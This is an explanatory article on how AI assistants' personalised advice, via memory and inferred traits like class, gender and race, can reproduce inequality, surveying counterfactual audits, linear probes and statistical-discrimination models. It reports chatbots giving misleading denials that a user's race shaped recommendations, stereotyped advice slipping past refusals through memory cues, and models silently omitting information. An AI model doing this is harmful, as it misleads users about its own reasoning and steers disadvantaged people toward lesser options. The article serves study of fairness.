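# How AI advice tailored to individuals can reproduce prejudice and material inequality

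## What tailored advice is and how it could carry inequality forward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can tailor their advice on pay, savings, study, purchases and health to what they know or infer about the user. This tailoring, also called personalisation, is often useful. A recipe for someone with a nut allergy, for example, should leave out nuts. But tailoring can also carry existing inequality forward by advising people who start with less to aim for less. This would happen if an assistant suggested a smaller pay rise or a cheaper course because it inferred that the user was poor, a woman or a member of a low-status caste.

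### What an assistant can know about its user

Each of these assistants runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. The model builds an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. Developers also adjust the model to favour answers people rate highly, a step called preference training. Anything in the model's input can change the answer, including the question's wording, earlier messages and any facts about the user that the software adds on its own.

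Memory is a feature that stores facts about a user or past conversations and supplies them to the model later. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two forms of it in ChatGPT. One keeps details that the user has asked it to remember, such as a name. The other draws on past chats, so if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may suggest it when they ask what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the second form has drawn on all of a user's past conversations unless the user switches it off, and the system now curates memories from them in the background. Google's Gemini also recalls past conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported in November that Google had begun letting users see, correct and delete what Gemini remembers about them.

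OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) shows how much such information can change an answer. It gives two replies to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT offers general tips, such as setting a target of an extra $1,500 by August, ordering fewer takeaways and cancelling unused subscriptions. With the accounts connected, it uses the user's $110,000 salary and about three months of spending to propose capping dining at $450 a month and shopping at $300, and automatically moving $500 a month into savings. The tailored reply is clearly more useful, and it is based on the user's records. A model without those records may still guess a user's income from other signs, and its advice can then look just as specific while being based on very little evidence.

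Those other signs are cues, which are anything that signals a user's group, such as a stated identity, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. The group may be a gender, a race, a caste or a level of socioeconomic status, meaning a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation. A question about night-shift pay or ski insurance often reveals a user's socioeconomic status without the user stating it. Implicit personalisation happens when a model adapts to a trait that it has inferred and the user has not stated.

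### Who asks, and what else they can turn to

The audience for this advice is already very large. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and more than 200 million ask it about money each month. The weekly health figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work.

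Only some of that use is advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a rough estimate of the share. In about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations, people asked what they themselves should do. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% work and careers, and 11% personal finance.

Estimates of how many people use language models for financial guidance vary widely. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys in which around half of American and British adults reported doing so. Gallup's figure is much lower, at 18% of the American adults who had sought any financial guidance in the past year, or about one in seven of all American adults (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Differences in the questions and in the people surveyed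 probably explain much of the gap, and the lower figure is safer to use.

People under financial stress may depend more on AI advice because fewer of them have professional help. The Gallup poll sorted people by whether their finances support the life they want, a measure related to income but not the same thing. Among Americans who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, against 15% of the financially fulfilled. The gap was much wider for financial advisers, whom 14% of the stressed and 60% of the fulfilled had worked with. Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not afford or reach a professional. A skewed recommendation does most damage to someone with no second opinion to compare it with, but that person's realistic alternative may be no advice at all, so an imperfect answer can still leave them better off.

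### Deciding about a person and advising one

Much of the research on unfair algorithms concerns systems used to make decisions about people, such as software that scores loan applications for a bank or ranks CVs for an employer. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness towards the people being assessed "third-person" fairness, because someone else is operating the system. They call fairness towards the person using the chatbot "first-person" fairness, and argue that it had received too little attention, since people may use a chatbot more often to write their own CV than to screen other people's.

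Tailored advice can treat people unequally without refusing anyone anything. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), an audit of the advice language models give on job negotiations, describes the recommendations as "individually plausible yet systematically different". Suppose a model advises a woman to negotiate for flexible hours and a man with the same CV and offer to negotiate for shares in the company. Each suggestion is sensible, so neither person has any reason to complain, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many such answers. An employer usually holds the records needed to compare the terms it offers men and women, but, as Born and colleagues point out, a candidate cannot see what an otherwise identical candidate was told.

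Users can choose whether to follow advice, whereas a rejected loan leaves them no such choice, and this limits the harm any single poor recommendation can do. How much it does so depends on how often people follow the advice, and the available figures suggest that they often do. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026), a market research report, found that 41% of Canadian AI users use it for financial advice and that 73% act on it. These figures are self-reported, and "acting on" advice could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to moving a pension. Anthropic also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which people were very likely to adopt AI guidance whether the stakes were low or high. Users also cannot weigh an option that the answer left out, and in a negotiation the issues nobody raises usually stay as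 they are.

### The counterfactual audit

The standard way to detect such patterns comes from research on hiring. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications, varying the names on comparable CVs. Applications with names like Emily or Greg had a callback rate 50% higher than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal. Because the experimenters assigned the names, differences in qualifications could not explain the result.

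A counterfactual audit applies this idea to AI. Researchers send the same request many times, change only the cue, and compare the answers. Eloundou and colleagues took opening messages from ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They used only opening messages because, once the first reply changes, the real user's next message may no longer make sense as a response to it. The name is a realistic cue to vary, since ChatGPT can hold a user's name in memory and Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for one. Other audits state the trait explicitly. Choukhmane and colleagues collected requests for financial advice from ordinary people and added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical text.

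One request that Eloundou and colleagues examined asked for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, and how often it suggested each kind varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A single pair of answers therefore cannot show how a model treats two groups, and even a pattern found across many answers to one wording may not hold for a slightly different wording.

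What an audit reports is usually a gap, the average difference between the answers given to two groups that made the same request:

Gap = mean answer for group A − mean answer for group B

In an invented example, a job applicant is offered a salary of $60,000 and asks an assistant what counteroffer to make. A researcher sends the assistant two versions of this request, five times each. The applicant mentions that their parents are lawyers in version A and cleaners in version B.

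| | Answers, in thousands of dollars | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (lawyers) | 68, 66, 70, 67, 69 | 68 |
| Version B (cleaners) | 67, 65, 68, 64, 66 | 66 |

The gap is 68 − 66, or $2,000 in favour of the lawyers' child. But the two sets of answers overlap, and comparing only the second answer to A with the third answer to B would put the cleaners' child $2,000 ahead. With five answers a side, the standard error of the gap (how much it would typically vary by chance if the researcher repeated the exercise) is about $1,000, so the true gap could still be zero. With 500 answers a side and the same spread, the standard error falls to about $100, and a $2,000 gap would be hard to attribute to chance. This is why Born and colleagues ran 86,000 queries. When the answer is a choice instead of a number, researchers can score it as 1 if it contains a given recommendation and 0 if it does not,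 and the gap becomes a difference in percentages.

Holding the request fixed isolates the effect of the cue, but the method's main limitation is that real people from different groups do not send identical requests. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names misses any effects of differences in writing style and subject. In the financial advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied, what men and women wrote mattered more than the label.

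### Three kinds of harm

A gap shows that two groups received different answers. Whether anyone was wronged, and how, depends on what differed.

The assistant may suggest different goals or options to different users. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of two users, Mary and John, who ask the same question. The assistant tells Mary she should become a nurse and John he should become a doctor. Both may get accurate and well-written guidance. There is no single correct answer to what a person ought to want, so the test has to be whether the user gave the assistant any reason to favour one goal over the other.

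An assistant can also give two users with the same goal different advice because it assumes they have different means, such as money, time or support. If both ask how to treat a bad knee, it might suggest a private scan and a course of physiotherapy to one and free exercise videos to the other. Its assumption that the second person can't pay for physiotherapy is either true or false, and it could have asked. If the assumption is true, the cheaper suggestion may be kind, but the user still loses something if the answer never mentions the better treatment or a way to get help with its cost.

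Finally, one group may get worse help than others, with more errors, vaguer explanations or missing warnings. This is the easiest harm to recognise, because researchers can often check answers against a correct one, and hardly anyone would defend it as good tailoring.

The three can occur separately, and a test for one may miss another. Eloundou and colleagues used names as the cue and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy or clarity between genders or races in OpenAI's models of the time. They did find harmful gender stereotypes, though in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs for randomly chosen English requests, and more often in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Born and colleagues likewise found the problem more in the goals of the advice than in its quality. The models emphasized caregiving and flexibility more for women, and pay and advancement more for men,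 without any information about what the candidates wanted.

### From cue to outcome

Tailored advice can turn an existing disadvantage into a further one only if six steps occur in order: cue, inference, assumption, recommendation, action and outcome. Suppose a user asks an assistant in March how to word a message to her landlord about late rent. The conversation stays in memory and becomes the cue. When she asks in September how to retrain as an accountant, the model infers from that conversation that she has a low income, then assumes that she cannot afford a degree and wants a quick return. It recommends a short bookkeeping certificate, and she acts on the advice by enrolling. The outcome is the difference between what she earns over the following decades and what she would have earned with a degree.

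The chain can break at any point. The rent may have been late because of a bank error. The model might ask about her budget, or describe the degree along with the grants that would pay for it, and she might ignore the suggestion or take the certificate and do very well. Most audits observe only the cue and the recommendation, so researchers have to work out the inference and the assumption from the pattern of answers. Action and outcome are even harder to study, because researchers have to follow real users over time or, as Choukhmane and colleagues did, simulate the lives of people who take the advice every year. If she ends up earning less, her later questions to the assistant are likely to contain more signs of a low income, and the next piece of advice will be based on them.

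## How an AI system works out who is asking

Some cues about a user's group change a language model's advice a good deal, while others hardly change it. A model can also encode the user's group internally without that information ever affecting an answer.

### The cues

The most obvious cue is a trait the user states, as when someone writes "I'm a single mother" before asking about night classes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of telling a model about the same user and found that highly explicit mentions produced more bias than subtler cues, though real users are less likely to state their traits so explicitly.

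Names come up more naturally, in a CV or at the end of an email the user wants polished. By June 2024 ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users, a figure that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) quote in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*.

The evidence on wording is mixed. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that phrasing associated with women or with men changed models' answers, while the name signed under the message did not. In Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues' *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), putting a request into a dialect linked to a racial group shifted university and neighbourhood recommendations only slightly, and often not detectably. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models accurately classified a speaker's gender from their voice but seldom adapted their answers to it. On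 age, the models' answers drifted towards ones suited to a child, even when the speaker was an adult.

People also reveal who they are through what they talk about, including their jobs, hobbies, holidays and money worries. Users are probably less likely to regard this as personal information than any other cue, and most research on implicit personalisation concerns it. Connected accounts can remove some of the guesswork, though an agent with access to an inbox may still have to estimate wealth from the emails.

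### Reading what a model represents about its user

Asking a model what it has inferred is unreliable because its reply is just more generated text. Researchers can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. At each of its layers, the model represents the latest piece of text as a list of numbers, which has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

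A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those lists. To build one for wealth, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote dialogues in which the user says outright that they are rich or poor, ran them through a model and recorded the activations at the end of each. The probe then learns a weight for every number in the list, plus a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b the constant. Training adjusts the weights until the score is positive for rich users and negative for poor ones. The researchers can then apply the probe to a conversation that doesn't mention money, and the score shows whether the activations are more like those for rich users or poor ones. Their dialogues also included other people, so that a poor user might have a rich neighbour. Otherwise the probe might have learned only to detect the word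 "rich".

In the three largest of the four open models tested, the probe scored a rich user above a poor one more than 98% of the time. It also responded to users who mentioned only a job. In GPT-OSS, the class score tracked the occupation's median wage fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), compared with about 0.4 in Magistral and Qwen3. Gender was easier to infer from a job than class, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 between the gender score and the share of women in the occupation.

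GPT-OSS could also infer who was asking from their tastes, but its accuracy varied. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the model with an American survey, it put pairs of items in the same order as the respondents 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, where guessing would give 50%. For class, the match was 89% for cars but only 51% for clothes.

It is easy to read too much into a probe's accuracy. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 as evidence that Llama builds an internal model of its user, and they designed a dashboard that lets people see and change these estimates. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later trained an ordinary text classifier on the words and letter sequences of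 the conversations, without a language model. It did almost as well, reaching 0.96 for socioeconomic status against the probe's 0.97. The conversations were synthetic and their wording revealed the users' traits, so the probes may have been picking up only the wording. Llama may still have had a model of its user, but the probes' accuracies cannot establish that.

A model may represent a user's identity without using it in its answers. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe identified the gender of the sign-off name about 72% of the time, yet the name had no effect on the answers. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti moved the activations along the direction their race probe had found, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France. The models were therefore using the representation,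 at least for that task.

### What models infer from hobbies and food

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) designed *Reading Between the Prompts* to isolate the effect of stereotypes in a conversation. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, covering age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. In each conversation, the simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating their group, and then asks for advice six times using fixed templates. The researchers filled the templates either with neutral items, such as bread or watching films, or with items that social science articles and an existing bias test associate with a group. These included miso soup for Asian users, beer for men, and friends joking about "me being lazy" for users of low socioeconomic status.

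The probes were trained only on the introductions, which largely answers the objection to the earlier work. "Hello, I'm an Asian person" doesn't mention miso soup, so if the probe reacts to the soup, the connection between being Asian and miso soup must come from the model. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe assigned the user to the group after six rounds, although the user never stated a group, first with neutral items and then with stereotyped ones.

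| Group the items suggest | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36 → 93 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Asian | 7 → 99 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
| Hispanic | 0 → 89 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 5 |
| High socioeconomic status | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Low socioeconomic status | 77 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The probes detected gender and race clearly in Gemma and partly in Llama, but detected class only in Gemma. Gemma's result for poorer users is hard to interpret because the probe already classified 77% of users as poorer after a neutral conversation about topics such as bread and films. Its readings became more random as neutral conversations went on, so some of that 77% is probably noise.

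In another set of conversations, users said they belonged to one group and then mentioned items associated with another. These items overrode stated gender most readily. When a user said he was a man and then talked about stereotypically female interests, Gemma's probe classified him as a man in 56% of conversations and as a woman in 41%. Llama's probe classified women with stereotypically male interests as men in 39% of conversations. Stated race was overridden mainly in Gemma, whose probe classified 74% of self-described Black users with stereotypically Hispanic tastes as Hispanic. Stereotypically white tastes had little effect.

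The probes usually classified users by their stated class, even when their tastes suggested a different one. Gemma's probe correctly classified 83% of high-income users who had tastes associated with poverty, and 90% of low-income users who had tastes associated with wealth. The figures for Llama were 77% and 94%. In both models, conflicting tastes changed the classification more often for high-income users than for low-income users.

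When simulated users directly asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama responded to a request for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture by writing about Korean street food and K-pop. Class was harder to detect this way because the researchers counted explicit mentions of a group, and an answer about which phone to buy rarely contains one. They did notice that Llama offered "high-end" options to users who had stated a high income and "budget-friendly" ones to users who had stated a low income, but the count included neither.

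### Real conversations give a weaker signal

Few people mention a stereotype in every message. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test with about 34,500 conversations between paid participants and language models. They added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers that three open models gave to different groups.

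The models were poor at working out who had written a conversation. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to identify the participants' traits, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it did no better than chance. Gaps in the advice were correspondingly small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. The recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

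Much of that variation came from the topic. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for a job. Topic can therefore act as a proxy for a demographic trait. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations, and Llama did not need to infer their age to produce this difference. Adding topics to the study's statistical model reduced the influence of demographic traits by a median of 14%, so topic accounts for only part of the group differences.

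This is the best evidence that inference about a user from a single ordinary conversation is weak, and it makes the 2025 results look like an upper limit. The evidence is weaker on class, because neither dataset included income, and people with little money have more reason to raise topics such as budget travel and job hunting. Many participants also started from a prompt the researchers had written, which hides differences in what people choose to talk about.

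AI models may infer the traits of people who fit a stereotype much more easily than average accuracy suggests. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which includes users in India, found that models quickly exposed the age, gender or nationality of people whose conversations matched the model's dominant archetypes.

### What memory adds

Memory can give a model far more information about a user than one conversation does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people who had requested their data under European law and donated it. Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of these memories, and it had saved the rest unprompted. Information about economic identity appeared in the memories of 62% of participants.

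An AI system can remember what a user tells it, and it can also infer things the user did not say. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) explain the distinction in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* with a user called Alice, who asks for help writing to her manager to request sick leave. The system can store the fact that she wants sick leave. From the same request, a model can also infer her role, how she gets on with her manager and what may be wrong with her health, though she stated none of these.

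Such conclusions can get past safeguards that block the same reasoning when a user asks for it openly. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. They then put a list of sports where an assistant's memories would go and asked GPT-5 to choose between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one. It recommended the male occupation in 83% of cases when the sports were associated with men, and in 63% when they were associated with women.

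An AI system with memory can also record a passing remark as a lasting trait. Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five recent models with a user who asks for help with something like organising a garage and mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the models recorded the remark in their notes in at least 99% of trials, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%. GPT-6 Luna's note included the instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language".

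With those notes in memory, four of the five models more often left out something the user needed to know when answering unrelated questions. Omissions rose by 5 to 14 percentage points, and in most cases nothing in the answer showed that something was missing. Part of the increase came from having any earlier chat in memory. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points. The evidence that models record the remark is therefore much stronger than the evidence that doing so affects their later answers.

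Political views from earlier conversations also carry over into answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) discussed abortion, guns, diversity programmes and vaccines with ChatGPT until it had stored conservative views in one account and liberal views in another. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often in the conservative account, and "democracy" and "global" more often in the liberal one. The study is small and qualitative, with only one account for each side.

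### Why users rarely notice

Kantharuban and colleagues tested what happens when a user who suspects that an answer was tailored asks the chatbot about it. They sent about 120,000 requests to popular chatbots of the time, asking for American universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race, while others only implied it, for example by mentioning that they volunteered for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers looked up what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race.

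Recommendations shifted strongly towards the user's own race when the user stated it, and by a smaller but consistent amount when the user only mentioned something associated with it. But recommendations for white users barely changed, because the answers to users who gave no hint of race already suited them. The reasons for the recommendations also varied. Even when only the dialect differed and every student described the same worry about cost, the chatbots emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work more for Black students.

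The researchers then asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When the user had only implied their race, the chatbots said yes at most 7.7% of the time. Their denials could be misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro denied that race had mattered, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 18% Black on average, compared with 11% when the request contained no sign of race. GPT-4o Mini's denials were roughly accurate for universities, as those it recommended to Black users averaged 11.2% Black in both cases.

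If a model falsely denies that it tailored its advice to the user, it isn't necessarily concealing anything, because it has no record of what it would have recommended to someone else. Neither the model nor the user can make that comparison, which is the only way to check the denial.

Users cannot rely on the memory page to see everything an assistant remembers about them. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July using chats with two invented users, who had 83 personal attributes, such as age, health and finances. ChatGPT's memory page then showed about 40% of the attributes, but ChatGPT revealed about 71% when asked specific questions. Claude retained the fewest attributes but kept every financial one. Gemini and Copilot showed users nothing, though Google has since added its memory summary.

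Even a complete list of stored facts would leave out the conclusions a model draws from them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that generates such conclusions from a person's ChatGPT history, and showed 18 regular users 215 examples about themselves. The users were more curious than alarmed, but most were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion, either because it misrepresented them or because they did not want the system to have that information. Some wanted the wrong conclusions corrected or removed. Users can't correct or remove a conclusion on an ordinary memory page if the model draws it while answering and never stores it.

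## How training data fills in what the user has not said

A user who asks which course to take rarely mentions everything an adviser would want to know. The woman who asked about retraining as an accountant said nothing about her savings, her grades or how long she was prepared to study. A model that answers without asking about such details has to fill them in almost entirely from patterns in the text it learned from.

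### How predicting text teaches associations

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what the author wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict slightly better next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Any clue about a person helps it predict what comes next. If a story introduces someone who left school at 16 and works nights, "warehouse" is more likely to come up later than "barrister". Learning this pattern improves the model's predictions, even if no author ever wrote that people who leave school early work in warehouses. The model learns in the same way which incomes, schools and tastes go with which groups of people in writing.

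Word embeddings, an older and simpler technique, make the process easier to see. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that act as its coordinates. The best-known method, word2vec, predicts each word in a large body of text from the words around it and adjusts the coordinates to improve the predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" can end up close even if they never appear together, because both occur near "work" and "job".

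*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) showed that directions in this space correspond to social distinctions. Subtracting the coordinates of "poor" from those of "rich" gives a line from poverty to wealth, and a word's position along it shows how strongly the texts associate the word with either. "Man" and "woman" give a gender line in the same way, with "nurse" and "nanny" towards the feminine end and "engineer" and "lawyer" towards the masculine end. Each time "nurse" appears in the same context as "she" or "her", training moves it slightly towards the feminine end. Words' positions on such lines corresponded closely to survey answers about race, class and gender.

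However, texts don't describe society evenly. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared embeddings with American census data and found that the embeddings tracked changes in stereotypes over the decades. But the gender bias in an embedding built from Google News was stronger than the numbers of men and women in each occupation could explain. A model trained on such text could therefore learn a larger difference between men and women than actually exists.

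Like the much simpler embeddings, today's language models associate ways of speaking with class. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked models to rate speakers of Standard Dutch and of Straattaal, a multi-ethnic street variety. Most of the models showed stereotypes on every attribute tested. The social class stereotype was especially strong, with the two groups' ratings more than 40 units apart on average.

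*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku on 15 pairs of matching sentences in African American English and Standard American English. Asked whether the speaker was a janitor or a software engineer, the model chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 Standard American English ones. Its answers hardly differed between the dialects when it was asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble. The test was small, and Kantharuban and colleagues' results on dialect showed that such associations need not affect advice much.

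### Accurate averages and exaggerated ones

A learned association can be roughly true. Most engineers in the United States are men, so a model that predicts an engineer is a man will usually be right. The model can exaggerate the association when it turns that prediction into an answer. If 85% of engineers are men, "man" is the best guess about any one of them, but a model that makes the best guess every time will describe them all as men.

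van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found this pattern on a large scale. They had four models invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations and compared the results with official labour statistics. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 came close. All four models greatly exaggerated the share of housekeepers who are Hispanic, by about 48 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 made 99.9% of them Hispanic.

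Other results went against the stereotype. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Of the software developers Gemini produced, 85% were women, compared with 20% in reality. The models reversed the real gender majority in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, 20 of them towards women. They also left out most of the gender pay gap. In the occupations with enough data, men's median earnings exceeded women's by about $7,600 a year, but three of the four models typically gave both the same salary. Training data evidently does not lead models to reproduce every real inequality, and van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some of the gender patterns when they later adjusted the models.

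Advice depends on the opposite inference, from a person's group to their circumstances. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave four older models a person's name or group and asked them to complete a profile. They distinguished stereotype bias, where a model consistently links a group with a trait, from deviation bias, where its profiles do not match the real population. Deviation bias can occur without stereotype bias. GPT-4o mini, for instance, made almost everyone a political liberal, whatever their race or gender.

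The class that models assigned to people varied between models, and sometimes within one model depending on how the request indicated race. When only a name suggested race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 12% of Black people as lower-class, compared with 4% of white people and nobody in the other groups. When the request stated the race, it described 42% of Black people as upper-class, compared with 8% of Asian people. Command R+ described 90% of white people as upper-class, and also 82% of people whose race the request did not specify. Each group had only about 50 profiles, so Claude's 12% and 4% represent six people and two. The study gives good evidence that models guess people's class inconsistently, but weak evidence of a general prejudice in one direction.

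Advice based on an accurate group average can still be wrong for an individual. Suppose that readiness for a demanding course, scored out of 100, averages 60 among students whose parents went to university and 50 among other students. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one student is picked at random from each group, the student from the lower-scoring group will be better prepared about 32% of the time. Advice based only on group averages would treat the less prepared student as the better prepared one in all of those pairs.

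An average also reflects what people have done under past conditions. If cost has kept most poor students from taking a degree, a model may correctly learn that poor students seldom take degrees. But that is weak evidence about whether a particular poor student would do well on a degree or could get a grant.

### A formula for filling the gaps

Economists call this kind of guessing statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by the average of their group because individual information is missing or noisy. The standard formula is:

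estimate = w × individual signal + (1 − w) × group average

The individual signal is the evidence about this particular person, such as a test score. The weight w runs from 0, where only the group counts, to 1, where only the individual does. It should depend on how reliable the signal is:

w = variance of true scores within the group ÷ (that variance + variance of the signal's errors)

Two students, one from each group above, both have a signal of 70. If the signal is a vague remark from a teacher, with a typical error of 30 points, w is 15² ÷ (15² + 30²), or 0.2. The estimate for the student from the higher-scoring group is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62. If the signal is a good test with a typical error of 7.5 points, w rises to 0.8.

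| Both students have a signal of 70 | Group average of 60 | Group average of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague signal (w = 0.2) | 62 | 54 | 8 |
| Precise signal (w = 0.8) | 68 | 66 | 2 |

The gap equals (1 − w) times the difference between the group averages, so vagueness and exaggeration each amplify the other's effect. If a model wrongly puts the second group's average at 40, the estimate for that student falls to 46 with the vague signal but only to 64 with the precise one.

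If the averages are right and the weight matches the reliability of the signal, the formula's estimates are correct on average among students with the same signal from the same group, and ignoring the group would make the typical error larger. But with the vague signal, the formula underestimates students whose true score is 70 by an average of 8 points in the higher-scoring group and 16 points in the other. Able students from the lower-scoring group are underestimated most, and they are also the students for whom ambitious advice could make the greatest difference.

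This formula describes how a language model's answers behave. No one has shown that a language model stores group averages, weighs them against evidence and adds up the result, and a quite different internal process could produce similar answers. The formula is still useful because it makes predictions. The gap should be largest when a request reveals only the group, and it should shrink as the information about the individual improves. It should never change direction if the group averages stay the same.

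### Testing the formula on school counselling

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing these predictions. They told six models to act as an experienced school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about students, such as whether a student was heading for service work or a professional career. Each answer counted as a score from 1 to 4.

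The researchers wrote 900 descriptions of students at nine levels of detail. The least detailed gave only a label and the situation, as in "a low-income student is being evaluated for college recommendations". Others added vague praise or criticism, and the most detailed gave school grades and attendance. Each description appeared with 14 labels for race and gender, class or immigrant background, and once with just "a student" as a control. The researchers asked three questions about each version and collected 243,000 answers.

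Class had the clearest effect. Given only the class label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the control and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above it, a gap of almost one point on a scale that spans three points. In college counselling, the differences from the control were −0.42 and +0.47. The models also expected low-income and working-class parents to be less involved in their children's schooling.

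More detail reduced the differences, as the formula predicts. The average difference from the control, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete grades and attendance. For the class labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 when the description also gave average grades. In the formula, a label alone means w = 0, and a fall of that size corresponds to a w of about 0.74. More detail may therefore be a remedy, at least for differences of this kind.

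The results for race and immigrant background are harder to explain as simple prejudice. In college counselling, when the description gave only the label, the models rated Asian girls 0.36 and Black girls 0.37 above the control. The rating for Asian girls matches a familiar stereotype, but the rating for Black girls is the opposite of what research on teachers has found. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 below the control for gifted programmes. Students who were the first in their families to go to college scored slightly above the control overall, while immigrant students scored lower for gifted programmes.

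Some results contradict the formula. When a description contained vague criticism, such as missed assignments, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. Black boys, for example, scored 0.56 higher for gifted programmes. A fixed group average cannot lower a student's rating in one description and raise it in another, but this happened when the models judged whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside causes. They blamed working-class students 0.23 points more than the unlabelled student when the description contained vague praise, but were 0.29 points more sympathetic to them when it contained average grades. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that later training overcorrected for known prejudices, but they did not test this.

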